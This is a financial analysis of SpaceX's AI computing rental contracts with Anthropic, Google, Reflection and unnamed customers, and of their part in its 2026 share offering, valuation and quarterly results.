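SpaceX rents computing to at least four large customers. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, more than Google's $920 million. SpaceX also signed deals in July and September, each worth about $1.1 billion a month, with customers it hasn't named. If every contract runs as agreed, SpaceX will collect about $4.5 billion in rent in December 2026, a fifth of it from Google.

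### The Anthropic agreements

Anthropic announced on May 6, 2026, that it would rent all of Colossus I, but didn't give the price. SpaceX published the terms two weeks later in its prospectus, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, after paying a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while SpaceX brought the capacity into service. The 35 months at the full fee come to $43.75 billion. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* gives a total of nearly $45 billion, which is about right with the first two months included.

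Either company can end the agreement at any time with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX can never count on more than about $3.75 billion of future rent from Anthropic. SpaceX said in its prospectus that it wanted to earn money from unused computing capacity while "still permitting reallocation of the capacity for our own internal initiatives", according to Westfield's *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026).

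Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* describes one agreement, for the 220,000 or more GPUs at Colossus I, while Quiroz-Gutierrez reports roughly 325,000 across both sites. The prospectus supports the larger rental, because it refers to "Cloud Services Agreements" in the plural and gives a single monthly fee for all of them. Anthropic probably announced only the part it could start using that month. It is not publicly known whether the companies agreed on the second site at the same time or a few days later.

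Ji reports in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* that Anthropic has exclusive use of Colossus I. xAI therefore had to do its own work elsewhere, and by May it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II.

### Why Anthropic needed the capacity

Anthropic had more customers than it could serve, especially for Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software. Claude Code needs a lot of inference for each task, as do the agents that Google's customers run. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly price, so Anthropic limits how much each can use in any five-hour period. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reported that the computing shortage had led to "aggressive rate caps" and a shift toward charging by use.

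Anthropic relaxed these limits on the day it announced the deal. It doubled the five-hour limits for most paid plans and stopped lowering them at busy times for individual subscribers. It also raised the limits for companies whose software uses its Claude Opus models. Anthropic attributed the changes to its other recent computing deals as well as the one with SpaceX, and was still waiting for some of SpaceX's chips at the time.

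Tom Brown, who is in charge of computing at Anthropic, wrote in May that the company would use the Colossus chips for inference. Colossus I suits that work because its mix of older and newer GPUs is a handicap mainly in training. Using the chips for inference also makes it easier for Anthropic to leave. A company training a model on a rented cluster has to finish or move the whole job first, whereas Anthropic can send its users' requests to other data centers a few at a time.

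Anthropic had already arranged much more computing than SpaceX could offer, but most of it was due later. An agreement with Amazon covers up to 5 gigawatts, with nearly 1 gigawatt due by the end of 2026. Google and the chip company Broadcom are to supply another 5 gigawatts, starting in 2027. Anthropic also had a $30 billion arrangement to use Microsoft's cloud and a $50 billion plan to build data centers in the US with Fluidstack, a data-center company. SpaceX appealed to Anthropic, as it did to Google, because it could deliver sooner. It offered Anthropic more than 300 megawatts within a month.

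Anthropic expressed interest in developing several gigawatts of computing in orbit with SpaceX, but it hasn't committed to buying any.

### Reflection

Reflection is a startup that develops open-source models, which other people can download and modify. It pays $150 million a month from July 1, 2026, through 2029 for GB300 chips at Colossus II, according to Axios. That comes to $6.3 billion over 42 months. After the first three months, either side may give 90 days' notice to end the deal. If those months began on July 1, Reflection is committed to about six months of rent, or $900 million.

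Reflection is much smaller than Anthropic or Google and was still training its models when it signed, so its rent probably comes mostly from investors. One of them is Nvidia, which put in $800 million, enough to cover a little over five months of rent. Nvidia also sold SpaceX the chips that Reflection rents. For now, SpaceX's income from Reflection depends on how long investors keep funding the company.

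### The July contracts and the Pentagon

SpaceX has not named the customer or customers for the $6.7 billion of six-month cloud business it signed in July. On its August results call, finance chief Bret Johnsen did not say whether there was more than one. An analyst on the call referred to "deals", but *SpaceX再签AI算力大单* (李, 2026), published in September, describes a single agreement.

Some analysts suspect that the customer is the US Defense Department, according to the same article. On July 17, Reuters' *Musk’s SpaceX in talks to provide computing power to the Pentagon* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that SpaceX was negotiating to give the department access to billions of dollars' worth of data-center capacity for running AI models. SpaceX signed the $6.7 billion of business at around the same time, which fits the analysts' suspicion.

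The Pentagon could be the customer, but little else supports the theory. The department normally publishes contracts of this size unless they are classified, and no such contract has become public. A large AI developer short of computing could have wanted the same chips on the same terms. The customer could even be Anthropic or Google, since SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, told investors in August that the company was "expanding and deepening" its AI partnerships.

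### The September contract

SpaceX signed another large contract in early September. Johnsen told a Goldman Sachs conference on September 10 that the contract would bring in $1.11 billion a month from December 1, according to The News International's *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer* (2026). Johnsen again did not name the customer. By early December, no one had publicly confirmed that the service had started.

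The fee is very close to the July one. Six months at $1.11 billion comes to $6.66 billion, which rounds to the $6.7 billion that Johnsen announced in August. One customer may have ordered the same amount of computing twice, or SpaceX may be offering blocks of a standard size. The match could also be a coincidence, particularly as the July business ramps up at first, so its full monthly fee is probably higher than the six-month average.

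Johnsen put SpaceX's annual income from renting out AI computing at $41.1 billion, according to ServerNews' *SpaceX/xAI заполучила загадочного заказчика, который будет приносить ей $13,3 млрд в год* (2026). That equals a year of full fees from Anthropic, Google, Reflection and the September customer, without the July contract. Johnsen may have left out the July contract because it lasts only six months. Alternatively, the September contract could extend or replace it, which would make SpaceX's rental income for December about $3.4 billion instead of $4.5 billion. The first explanation is more likely because Johnsen presented the September deal as an additional one.

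At Google's price, the July and September deals would together pay for about 265,000 GPUs, more than the roughly 210,000 that the other tenants had not rented by mid-June. SpaceX therefore needs the new chips it planned to install in the second half of 2026 to supply both deals.

SpaceX has not announced a larger contract with Google, and there is no report that any customer has left.

### The contracts compared

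The table gives full fees and leaves out the ramp periods. It lists the most likely chip count for Anthropic and site for Google, but neither is confirmed.

| Customer | Monthly fee | Term at the full fee | Hardware | Notice | Site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.25 billion | July 2026 to May 2029 | About 325,000 GPUs, mostly H100 and H200 | 90 days, at any time | Colossus I and II |
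| Google | $920 million | October 2026 to June 2029 | About 110,000 GPUs, type not disclosed | 90 days, after December 31, 2026 | Probably Colossus II |
| Reflection | $150 million | July 2026 to the end of 2029 | GB300, number not disclosed | 90 days, after the first three months | Colossus II |
| Unnamed, July | About $1.12 billion on average | Six months from October 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
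| Unnamed, September | $1.11 billion | From December 2026, end not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

SpaceX got firmer commitments from Google and Reflection than from Anthropic, its first large customer. Anthropic could have given notice on the day it signed, but Google and Reflection must each pay the full fee for about six months. The July business also covers six months. These firmer terms may be part of what Johnsen meant by saying in August that the economics were getting better with each agreement.

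Johnsen said in September that either SpaceX or the customer can end nearly all of SpaceX's computing contracts early, after a few months, according to 李. Like Musk in May, Johnsen explained that SpaceX may need the computing for its own AI products.

The notice clauses go a long way toward explaining the $14.1 billion of contracted sales that SiliconANGLE reported for the second-quarter agreements. At the end of June, Anthropic, Google and Reflection could not avoid paying roughly the following amounts at the full fee:

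- Anthropic: $3.75 billion for the 90-day notice period.
- Google: $5.52 billion for October 2026 through March 2027.
- Reflection: $0.9 billion for July through December 2026.

Together these come to $10.2 billion, which leaves $3.9 billion unexplained. SpaceX had already earned $1.6 billion from the agreements by the end of June and may have included that amount in its total. Google's reduced fees for the summer could account for much of the rest.

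If SpaceX also counted only unavoidable rent for the July business, the $6.7 billion may be the guaranteed part of a longer contract. Johnsen spoke of revenue "over a six-month period", which doesn't rule that out.

### Dependence on a few customers

In its second-quarter filing, SpaceX reported that "Customer B" supplied 19.5% of its revenue. The Next Web takes this customer to be Anthropic. US accounting rules require a company to disclose when a single customer provides at least 10% of its revenue, but the company doesn't have to name the customer.

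The revenue figures support identifying Customer B as Anthropic. SpaceX's revenue for the quarter was $7.8 billion, so Customer B paid about $1.5 billion, slightly less than the $1.6 billion SpaceX earned from its new computing contracts. Anthropic was the only large tenant for most of that time. The main alternative is the US government, which buys launches, satellite services and Starlink. Starlink sales to businesses and governments alone came to $1.81 billion, so the US government could conceivably have spent $1.5 billion across the company. Anthropic is still the better guess, because if it were not Customer B, its rent would have to appear in the filing under another letter.

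If Customer B is Anthropic, it supplied about 95% of SpaceX's income from the new rentals. It would also have paid an estimated average of $760 million a month for two months, about 60% of the full monthly rate of $1.25 billion. Neither company has published the reduced fee.

Anthropic's share of SpaceX's total revenue should have risen in the third quarter, the first at the full fee. Three months of rent come to $3.75 billion, which is 26% of the $14.6 billion in company-wide revenue that Gerut reported and half of the AI segment's revenue.

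The new contracts reduce this dependence. Anthropic would pay about 27% of December's rent if all five entries in the table are paid in full. The July and September business would account for about a quarter each, Google a fifth and Reflection 3%. But the rentals are also becoming a larger part of SpaceX's business. The company expects revenue of at least $8.3 billion for December, and the four largest entries would provide just over half of it. Starlink's revenue, by contrast, is spread across about 12 million subscribers.

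Having several tenants protects SpaceX if only one of them has a problem, such as Reflection running out of money. It helps much less if the price of computing falls, because all of them would have a reason to leave or ask for a lower rent at the same time. A long power failure at Colossus II would also affect several of them at once.

Anthropic is the customer SpaceX would find hardest to replace, but it could rent computing elsewhere. In July it was in talks with Meta over a deal worth up to $10 billion over two years, which would be up to about a third of its monthly payments to SpaceX. By the end of 2026, Amazon is due to provide nearly twice the capacity that Anthropic's chips at SpaceX probably need. But Anthropic may need all of Amazon's capacity for new customers, as its shortage in the spring came from demand growing faster than its suppliers could build.

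## The contract's part in SpaceX's share offering

SpaceX disclosed the Google contract six days before it sold its shares. By then, Google and Anthropic had agreed to pay a combined total of about $26 billion a year at the full rate, more than SpaceX's total 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion. The Google contract made the AI business look much stronger, but it didn't raise the offer price, which SpaceX had already put at $135 a share. The rentals' contribution to the company's value is disputed. One analyst's report valued the same forecast of AI revenue at either $187 billion or $1.2 trillion, depending on how it treated growth.

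### What SpaceX was selling

SpaceX sold 555.6 million shares at $135 each on June 11, 2026, raising $75 billion. That was already the largest initial public offering in history, according to Saini's *SpaceX IPO haul rises to $85.7 billion after underwriters exercise greenshoe* (2026). The underwriters, the banks that handled the sale, then used their option to buy another 83.3 million shares. SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) puts the total proceeds at about $85.7 billion. All the shares together would come to $86.25 billion at $135 each, and SpaceX doesn't explain the difference.

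At the offer price, SpaceX was worth about $1.77 trillion. All the shares in the offering were new, so the money went to the company and not to earlier investors. In its presentation to investors, SpaceX put expanding AI computing first among its plans for the money.

SpaceX also told investors that its products could compete for a market of $28.5 trillion, of which AI made up $26.5 trillion. Business software accounted for $22.7 trillion of the AI figure, and AI infrastructure, which includes renting out computing, accounted for $2.4 trillion. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, wrote in *Revisiting the SpaceX Valuation* (2026) that the AI estimate "borders on fantasy". He estimated the market for AI products and services sold to businesses at $3 trillion to $4 trillion.

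The existing business was much smaller. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) concluded from the May prospectus that the offering depended more on expected growth than on current results.

### The accounts before the offering

SpaceX's AI segment had revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Financial Review* (2026), which summarizes the prospectus figures. The segment lost $2.5 billion before interest and tax, about three dollars for every dollar of revenue. In 2025, advertising on X brought in $1.8 billion of the segment's $3.2 billion in revenue.

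The segment also spent $7.7 billion on buildings, chips and equipment in that quarter. SpaceX as a whole spent $10.1 billion, while its operations produced $1.0 billion in cash. At that pace, the offering's proceeds would cover the gap for a little over two years.

The table shows what SpaceX's first-quarter results would have been if Google and Anthropic had both paid their full fees. It uses the running costs and six-year lifetime estimated earlier for Google's chips, and assumes the accounts already included the cost of Anthropic's chips.

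| AI segment, $ billion | First quarter of 2026, as reported | With both contracts at the full fee |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0.8 | 7.3 |
| Operating profit or loss | −2.5 | About 3.4 |
| Adjusted EBITDA | −0.6 | About 5.7 |
| Capital spending | 7.7 | 7.7 |

On these assumptions, the two contracts turn a large loss into a profit. But adjusted EBITDA, which excludes chip depreciation, would still be about $2 billion less than the segment's capital spending. SpaceX would have needed outside money, or cash from Starlink, to keep building at the same pace.

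The contracts also made the share price look less extreme. At $135 a share, investors were paying about 95 times SpaceX's 2025 revenue. Adding a year of Anthropic's fees to that revenue lowers the multiple to about 52, and adding Google's as well lowers it to about 40. This comparison is generous because it counts income that customers can cancel. Investors already knew about Anthropic from the May prospectus. Google was a second large customer, paying more per chip, which made the Anthropic contract look less like a one-off. Babu wrote on the day of the disclosure that the deal strengthened SpaceX's "AI narrative".

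### Why SpaceX had to disclose the deal

Under US law, buyers can sue a company if its offering documents leave out a fact that a reasonable investor would consider important. SpaceX had filed the latest version of its prospectus on June 3, and investors were using it to decide how many shares to order. Two days later, SpaceX signed a contract with an annual fee equal to 59% of its 2025 revenue, so it could hardly have argued that the contract was unimportant.

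A free writing prospectus let SpaceX add the information at once, without rewriting the main document. SpaceX also had to describe the conditions, because investors could have complained that it had misled them if it had announced $920 million a month without mentioning the delivery deadline and the notice clause.

SpaceX had similar duties abroad. On the day it signed the Google agreement, the German regulator approved its *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026), which covered Germany and six other European countries. EU rules require a company to publish a supplement if a "significant new factor" comes up while such an offer is open, and this offer was due to stay open until about June 11.

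These rules explain why SpaceX published the deal when it did, but not why the two companies signed it that week. SpaceX had a reason to want good news before the sale, but the deal had a limited effect on the offering itself. SpaceX's investor presentation, posted online on June 4, already gave a price of $135 and an offering of 555.6 million shares, and neither changed after the announcement. SpaceX and its bankers may have expected the Google deal when they chose the price, and the news may have brought in more orders, but outsiders can't tell whether either happened.

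### Rent, model sales or a growth option

The value an investor puts on the contracts depends on what kind of income they think the contracts provide. The most cautious approach is to treat Google's payments as rent for a fixed period. If Google stays for the full term, it would pay $30.4 billion, about $19 billion more than the estimated cost of building and running its cluster, before interest and tax. That $19 billion is about 1% of SpaceX's value at the offer price.

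Brian DeChesare, who teaches financial modeling, got a similar result with a different method. In *SpaceX IPO Update*, he added rental income in line with the Google deal, plus a little more, to a model that already assumed rapid growth in rentals. This raised his valuation of SpaceX by between $20 billion and $40 billion. With the purchase of Cursor and what he called "very generous assumptions", the increase was between $50 billion and $100 billion.

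Investors often use a quicker method, which is to multiply a year's revenue by what the market pays for similar companies. Franco Granda, an analyst at the research company PitchBook, did this for each of SpaceX's businesses (Granda (2026), in *SpaceX Update*). He forecast AI infrastructure revenue of $16.3 billion for 2026. At the full fee, Anthropic and Google would provide about $10.3 billion of it. The typical AI infrastructure company was worth 11.4 times its annual revenue:

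$16.3 billion × 11.4 ≈ $187 billion

Granda then adjusted for growth by comparing how much investors pay for each percentage point of it at different companies. SpaceX's AI revenue was growing so fast that this adjustment put the value of the same $16.3 billion at $1.18 trillion, or about 73 times revenue.

Almost $1 trillion of value therefore came from the growth rate. The growth rate is a weak basis for valuing these contracts, because much of the growth came from two customers starting to rent in a single year. SpaceX can't repeat that growth without building and renting out several times as much capacity. Even 11.4 times revenue may be too high for income from contracts that customers can end on 90 days' notice, since other AI infrastructure companies often have multi-year contracts.

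An investor who expects SpaceX to make its money from selling Grok has to estimate instead how much of the market Grok can win, and at what profit. Damodaran published his valuation on June 4, a day before the Google deal, but he knew about the Anthropic deal. After reading the prospectus, he raised his long-term target for AI revenue from $80 billion to $160 billion a year and cut the expected operating margin from 45% to 25%. Annual operating profit at the target therefore rose only from $36 billion to $40 billion, and SpaceX would have to invest much more to reach it. He valued SpaceX's equity at about $1.3 trillion, or roughly $100 a share.

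Google's and Anthropic's rent would supply about a sixth of Damodaran's $160 billion target. capefearadvisors compared the contracts with this target, but the contracts are poor evidence for it because they show that other companies want SpaceX's chips, while the target depends on businesses wanting its AI products.

SpaceX's computing can also be seen as a growth option, meaning a chance to invest more later if the prospects are good. Its sites, power equipment and chips would let it expand Grok quickly, and the rent helps pay for them in the meantime. But SpaceX gives up the rent if it takes the chips back for Grok, so an investor who adds the full value of the rentals to the full value of a Grok trained on the same chips counts those chips twice.

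Analysts also disagreed about how much investors were paying for AI. Granda valued rockets and Starlink at about $1.5 trillion, which would leave less than $300 billion of the offer price for AI. But that valuation placed both businesses near the top of their peer groups. At his growth-adjusted medians, they would be worth about $480 billion, leaving $1.3 trillion for AI.

DeChesare also reports that Morningstar valued the whole company at $780 billion, or $63 a share, after weighting several scenarios by probability. Morningstar's and Damodaran's estimates were both well below the offer price.

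### Income that can end and costs that cannot

Critics objected most to the contrast between SpaceX's income from the contracts and its spending. News reports put the two contracts at about $75 billion in total, but capefearadvisors calculated that Google and Anthropic, which can cancel with 90 days' notice, had committed to at most about $9 billion of it. SpaceX can't recover what it has already spent on chips and buildings.

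SpaceX had other large commitments. In April it had obtained an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares. According to its May prospectus, it would owe Cursor $10 billion if it ended that agreement. That was more than all the rent Google and Anthropic were obliged to pay. SpaceX went ahead with the purchase, so it didn't owe the fee.

The newsletter also questioned Damodaran's assumption that SpaceX had no chance of failing, noting SpaceX's own warning that it would need continued access to the capital markets. The $25 billion of bonds that SpaceX sold after the offering give both sides some support. SpaceX did need more money, as the newsletter expected, but investors were willing to lend it.

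The main reply to the critics is that SpaceX doesn't depend on any one tenant, because it can rent the same chips to someone else as long as computing is scarce. Granda called the AI part of the valuation "real but fragile" for this reason. He argued that the only lasting advantage in AI infrastructure was owning capacity during a shortage, and that investors were betting on the shortage continuing, not on xAI building the best model. He estimated that renting out all 1.5 gigawatts SpaceX then planned could bring in nearly $60 billion a year.

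The large contracts SpaceX has signed since then support this reply. But finding new customers wouldn't protect it from a general fall in rental prices. Because its building costs would stay the same, the critics are right that its shareholders bear most of that risk.

Granda's case for higher income also depends on SpaceX building on time. He checked 41 past SpaceX promises with known outcomes and found that the company had kept about two thirds of them, but only 17% on schedule. None of his categories covered data centers, which SpaceX has built unusually fast, so the record is more relevant to its plans for rockets and Mars than to Google's chips.

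Shareholders have little influence over how SpaceX handles these risks. Musk kept about 83.5% of the votes after the offering, so he can decide whether chips go to tenants or to Grok. Damodaran worried most that SpaceX would overreach in AI and that shareholders could do little to stop it.

### The share price since the offering

The shares began trading on June 12 and closed that day at about $161, up 19% (SiliconANGLE, *After raising record $75B in IPO, Elon Musk's SpaceX pops 20%*, 2026). Two trading days later they reached $201.68, valuing SpaceX at about $2.64 trillion (Morningstar, *SpaceX rally continues, expanding sky-high valuations*, 2026). They later rose above $225, but had fallen below the offer price by early August (Brown, *SpaceX shares priced at $135 in June's record-breaking IPO, spiked above $225*, 2026).

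| Date, 2026 | Share price, $ |
|---|---|
| June 11 (offer price) | 135.00 |
| June 12 | About 161 |
| June 15 | 192.50 |
| June 16 | 201.68 |
| October 28 | 145.23 |
| November 27 | 127.44 |
| December 4 | About 132 |

EconoTimes' *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026) gives the two autumn prices, and the December price is calculated from a percentage change in its *SPCX Pares Premarket Gain to 1.51% After Reaching $137.17* (2026). By December 4, an investor who bought in the offering had lost about 2%, and one who bought at the close on June 16 had lost about a third.

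Some investors connected the early rise in SpaceX's shares with computing. In a June 18 broadcast, the investor Gavin Baker argued that people were buying SpaceX for its gigawatts of computing capacity, not for Mars, and pointed to the price Google was paying, according to Monexus (2026). But no known report ties a particular rise or fall in the shares to the Google contract. The first day's gain added about $340 billion to SpaceX's value, more than ten times the total Google would pay through June 2029.

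The number of shares available to trade also affected the price. Only about 4% of SpaceX's shares could be traded at first, because most earlier owners had agreed not to sell for a set period. Granda warned that with so few shares available, a single piece of news could move the price by 20% to 30%. The first of those restrictions was due to end on August 6, which Brown reported could more than quadruple the number of shares available. Musk cannot sell his shares, about half the company, until June 2027.

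## Rental income in SpaceX's results since the offering

SpaceX has reported results for two quarters since its share offering, and neither includes Google's full fee. The AI segment lost $1.26 billion in the second quarter of 2026, then made an operating profit of $431 million in the third, when Anthropic paid its full fee for the first time. The rentals don't bring in enough cash to pay for the chips SpaceX is buying. At December's rates they would produce about $12 billion a quarter after running costs, but the AI segment's capital spending was $16.4 billion in the third quarter.

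### How a monthly fee becomes revenue

SpaceX earns Google's fee as it provides access to the chips, so it records $920 million of revenue for each full month of service, whether or not Google has paid yet. It can't record the contract's full $30.4 billion value at signing. If Google pays in advance, SpaceX records the money as deferred revenue, a liability, because it still owes Google the service. It records any unpaid fees for service it has already provided as a receivable.

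SpaceX's revenue from the agreement for the months before October depends on why Google's fee was reduced. If Google paid less because it had fewer chips, revenue would match the reduced fee. If the reduced fee was an introductory discount on chips Google already had, US accounting rules would generally require SpaceX to spread the discount over the period Google had committed to, so revenue for the summer would be higher than the fees for those months. The first explanation is more likely, because SpaceX links the reduced fee to the ramp-up of capacity.

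SpaceX records its spending on a cluster as an asset and deducts part of it from profit each quarter as depreciation. An $8.7 billion cluster that lasts six years adds about $360 million to quarterly costs, while Google's full fee adds $2.76 billion to quarterly revenue. The segment can therefore report a profit while spending far more cash than it takes in.

### The second quarter

The table shows how quickly the AI segment changed in 2026, with figures in billions of dollars. Figures for the first two quarters come from SpaceX's second-quarter results release (2026). For the third quarter, most of the company-wide figures come from Gerut, and adjusted EBITDA comes from *SpaceX's stock soars as Elon Musk reveals crushing earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026).

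| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI revenue | 0.8 | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| AI operating profit or loss | −2.5 | −1.3 | 0.4 |
| AI capital spending | 7.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 |
| Company revenue | 4.7 | 7.8 | 14.6 |
| Company operating profit or loss | −1.9 | −0.1 | 2.8 |
| Company adjusted EBITDA | 1.1 | 3.5 | 8.8 |
| Company capital spending | 10.1 | 18.4 | 19.6 |

The new rentals brought in $1.6 billion in the second quarter, most of it probably from Anthropic. The rest of the segment had revenue of about $960 million, including $367 million from advertising on X. That $960 million was 17% more than the whole segment's revenue in the first quarter, so Grok and X were growing too, but they accounted for less than a tenth of the segment's revenue growth.

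The segment's adjusted EBITDA rose from a loss of $609 million to a profit of $1,146 million. This improvement of $1,755 million was slightly larger than the $1,743 million increase in revenue, so the segment's costs, excluding depreciation, share-based pay and restructuring, were almost the same as in the first quarter, at $1.4 billion.

Costs hardly rose because SpaceX was renting out chips it already owned and ran. The breakdown of its costs supports this explanation. Cost of revenue, the cost of serving customers, rose by $650 million, while research and development costs fell by about $200 million. SpaceX probably moved some chips from developing Grok to serving Anthropic, and moved their costs from research and development to cost of revenue.

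Adjusted EBITDA leaves out $1.9 billion of depreciation and amortization in the AI segment and $516 million of share-based pay. Subtracting both from the $1.1 billion profit gives the $1.26 billion operating loss. If costs had been the same without the new rentals, the operating loss would have been about $2.9 billion.

In August, The Primer Desk (2026), an anonymous research report on SpaceX, described the Connectivity segment, which includes Starlink, as the only one with an operating profit. That was true in the second quarter but not in the third.

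### The third quarter

The AI segment's profit of $431 million is consistent with the company-wide figures. SpaceX made $2.79 billion from operations, of which Connectivity contributed $2.37 billion. That leaves about $420 million for AI and Space together, so the Space segment must have roughly broken even.

AI revenue rose by $5.0 billion from the second quarter, but the segment's operating result improved by only $1.7 billion. That is about 34 cents for each additional dollar of revenue, compared with 70 cents in the second quarter. SpaceX was adding chips as well as renting out existing ones, and it had taken on Cursor's costs.

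The difference between SpaceX's adjusted EBITDA and its operating result grew from $3.7 billion in the second quarter to $6.0 billion in the third, based on Wheatley's and Gerut's figures. This difference is a rough measure of non-cash costs, since it consists mainly of depreciation, amortization and share-based pay. Some of the increase may come from the purchase of Cursor, because a buyer usually has to charge part of the purchase price against profit over several years.

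SpaceX's net income of $4.4 billion is a poor measure of how the rentals are doing. It exceeded operating income by $1.6 billion, so at least that much came from items outside operations, such as interest, investment gains or tax benefits.

### Where the third-quarter AI revenue came from

The contracts allow a reasonable estimate of where more than half of the AI revenue came from, assuming that Anthropic and Reflection paid their full fees from July 1 and that Grok and X earned the same as in the second quarter.

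| Source | Revenue, $ billion | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.75 | Three months at the full fee |
| Reflection | 0.45 | Three months at the full fee |
| Advertising, Grok and X subscriptions | 0.96 | Same as the second quarter |
| Cursor, Google's ramp-up and everything else | 2.40 | Remainder |
| Total | 7.56 | Reported |

Outsiders can't divide the remaining $2.4 billion precisely, because neither Google's reduced fee nor the date it began is public. The next table shows how much would be left for Cursor, growth in Grok and any other customers if Google's payments over the three months averaged various shares of its full fee.

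| Google's average payment | Google's revenue, $ billion | Left for Cursor and others, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 2.4 |
| A quarter of the full fee | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Half of the full fee | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Three quarters of the full fee | 2.1 | 0.3 |

Google probably paid something before October, because Cursor is unlikely to have supplied the whole $2.4 billion. SpaceX had not completed its purchase of Cursor by August 4, so Cursor contributed for less than two months. To supply $2.4 billion in that time, Cursor would have needed revenue of at least $15 billion a year. SpaceX's $60 billion purchase price would then have been only about four times Cursor's annual revenue, which is low for a fast-growing software company. Grok's growth or an unannounced customer could also account for part of the gap.

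Google's full fee began on October 1. If SpaceX delivered all the chips on time, it will record $2.76 billion from Google for October through December. The increase from the third quarter will be smaller if Google was already paying a reduced fee. For example, if Google paid half the full fee throughout the third quarter, the increase would be about $1.4 billion.

SpaceX will probably publish its fourth-quarter results in late January or February 2027. By then both companies will have the right to give notice, so investors may learn how much Google added to revenue only after Google or SpaceX has decided to end the contract.

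### What the backlog counts

At the end of June, SpaceX had a backlog of $47.5 billion across the whole company, including rocket launches, government satellite contracts and Starlink service for businesses. In the second quarter, the US government awarded SpaceX more than $6 billion in contracts for Starshield, the company's satellite network for national security customers.

The backlog can't include the full value of the rental contracts, because Anthropic's and Google's alone are worth far more than the backlog. SpaceX probably leaves out any period that either side can cancel, as it does for contracted sales, a related figure that, unlike backlog, includes revenue already earned.

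The second quarter's cloud agreements accounted for $14.1 billion of contracted sales, of which $12.5 billion was still to come. If SpaceX applies the same rule to its backlog, these agreements made up about a quarter of it. The $6.7 billion of business signed in July and the September contract came too late to be included.

Backlog normally shrinks as a company does the work, unless it signs new contracts. Anthropic's part stays at about $3.75 billion as long as neither side gives notice, because the notice period moves forward every day. Google's part was $5.5 billion at the start of October and will fall to about $2.8 billion by the end of December. It will then stay close to that level until the last three months of the contract, unless either company ends it early.

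A stable backlog would therefore show only that neither Anthropic's nor Google's contract had been ended yet, not that the companies intend to stay for years. Backlog also understates what SpaceX is likely to earn, since most Starlink households pay by the month and customers can stay well beyond their committed period.

### The $100 billion run-rate target

On the August results call, finance chief Bret Johnsen said SpaceX was on course for $100 billion of annualized revenue by the end of 2026, calculated as December's expected revenue multiplied by 12. That requires $8.33 billion in December. SpaceX averaged $4.9 billion a month in the third quarter, so it needed to increase its monthly revenue by 71% in about four months.

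New rentals account for most of that increase. The table adds December's expected rent to the other businesses' average monthly revenue in the third quarter. This calculation assumes that Google paid an average of half its full fee from July through September.

| Source | December revenue, $ billion |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google and Reflection | 2.32 |
| July contracts | 1.12 |
| September contract | 1.11 |
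| Connectivity | 1.75 |
| Space | 0.59 |
| Cursor, Grok and X | 0.66 |
| Total | 7.55 |

Annualized, this is $91 billion. Connectivity revenue rose by nearly $1 billion from the second quarter to the third, and another increase of that size would add at least $0.3 billion to December's total. On the same assumption about Google, a full month of Cursor would add about $0.2 billion more than the table includes. These additions bring the estimate to $8.05 billion for the month, or $97 billion a year.

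The target is therefore achievable. The July contracts could make up the remaining difference, because their December fee is probably higher than the six-month average. But the estimate depends on the September customer paying in full from December 1. If that contract starts late, or if it replaced the July business instead of adding to it, the annualized figure drops to about $83 billion.

Musk was more confident on the August call, saying that the $100 billion was "not a question mark" and that SpaceX would get there "if we basically did nothing". The September contract accounts for $13 billion of the $97 billion in this estimate. In August, SpaceX either already expected a deal like it or was counting on much faster growth elsewhere.

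SpaceX could reach the target without having $100 billion of revenue secured for 2027. The run rate counts a year of the July contracts' monthly fee instead of six months, which doubles their value. Even if no one gives notice, customers other than the September one will be committed to only about $10 billion of rent at the end of December.

Launch timing may also make December unusual. SpaceX records launch revenue when it delivers a customer's payload to orbit, so an additional $100 million of launches in December would add $1.2 billion to the run rate. The fourth-quarter total will be a better guide to 2027 than December alone.

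### Capital spending, cash and debt

SpaceX spent $48.1 billion on buildings, equipment and other long-lived assets in the first nine months of 2026, about $40 billion of it on AI. A full quarter of Google's fees would have covered about 15 days of SpaceX's AI capital spending in the third quarter.

SpaceX's shares fell 13.6% the day after it published its second-quarter results, even though revenue was above forecasts. They closed at $125.33 on August 4, just before the results, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026), and at $108.27 the next day, according to The Primer Desk. The fall was possibly due in part to spending. Patra and Kapadia (2026), in *SpaceX postQ*, reported that after the results analysts expected significantly higher capital spending, although they also sharply raised their earnings estimates. The shares rose by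 more than 8% in late trading after the third-quarter results, Wheatley reports.

The gap between SpaceX's adjusted EBITDA and its capital spending narrowed from $14.8 billion in the second quarter to $10.8 billion in the third. Adjusted EBITDA, an imperfect substitute for cash flow, covered 45% of capital spending in the third quarter, up from 19% in the second. SpaceX also has other costs, such as interest and radio frequencies for its mobile phone service. In October it agreed to buy licenses for a reported $8 billion, according to Gerut.

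SpaceX had $100 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of June, enough to cover a gap like the third quarter's for more than two years. The $25 billion of bonds it sold that month also improved its position, because it used part of the money to repay a $20 billion short-term loan. It had taken out the loan in March to refinance xAI's debts, which included notes with an interest rate of 12.5%, according to The Primer Desk. The new bonds carry an average rate of less than half that and cost about $1.5 billion a year in interest, less than two months of Google's full fee.

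Analysts expect SpaceX to borrow much more. Gerut cites forecasts that its capital spending will reach $197.4 billion in fiscal 2028 and its debt will reach $350 billion in 2029. At the bonds' average rate, interest on that debt would be about $20 billion a year, more than three quarters of Anthropic's and Google's combined full fees.

### When the rentals would pay their own way

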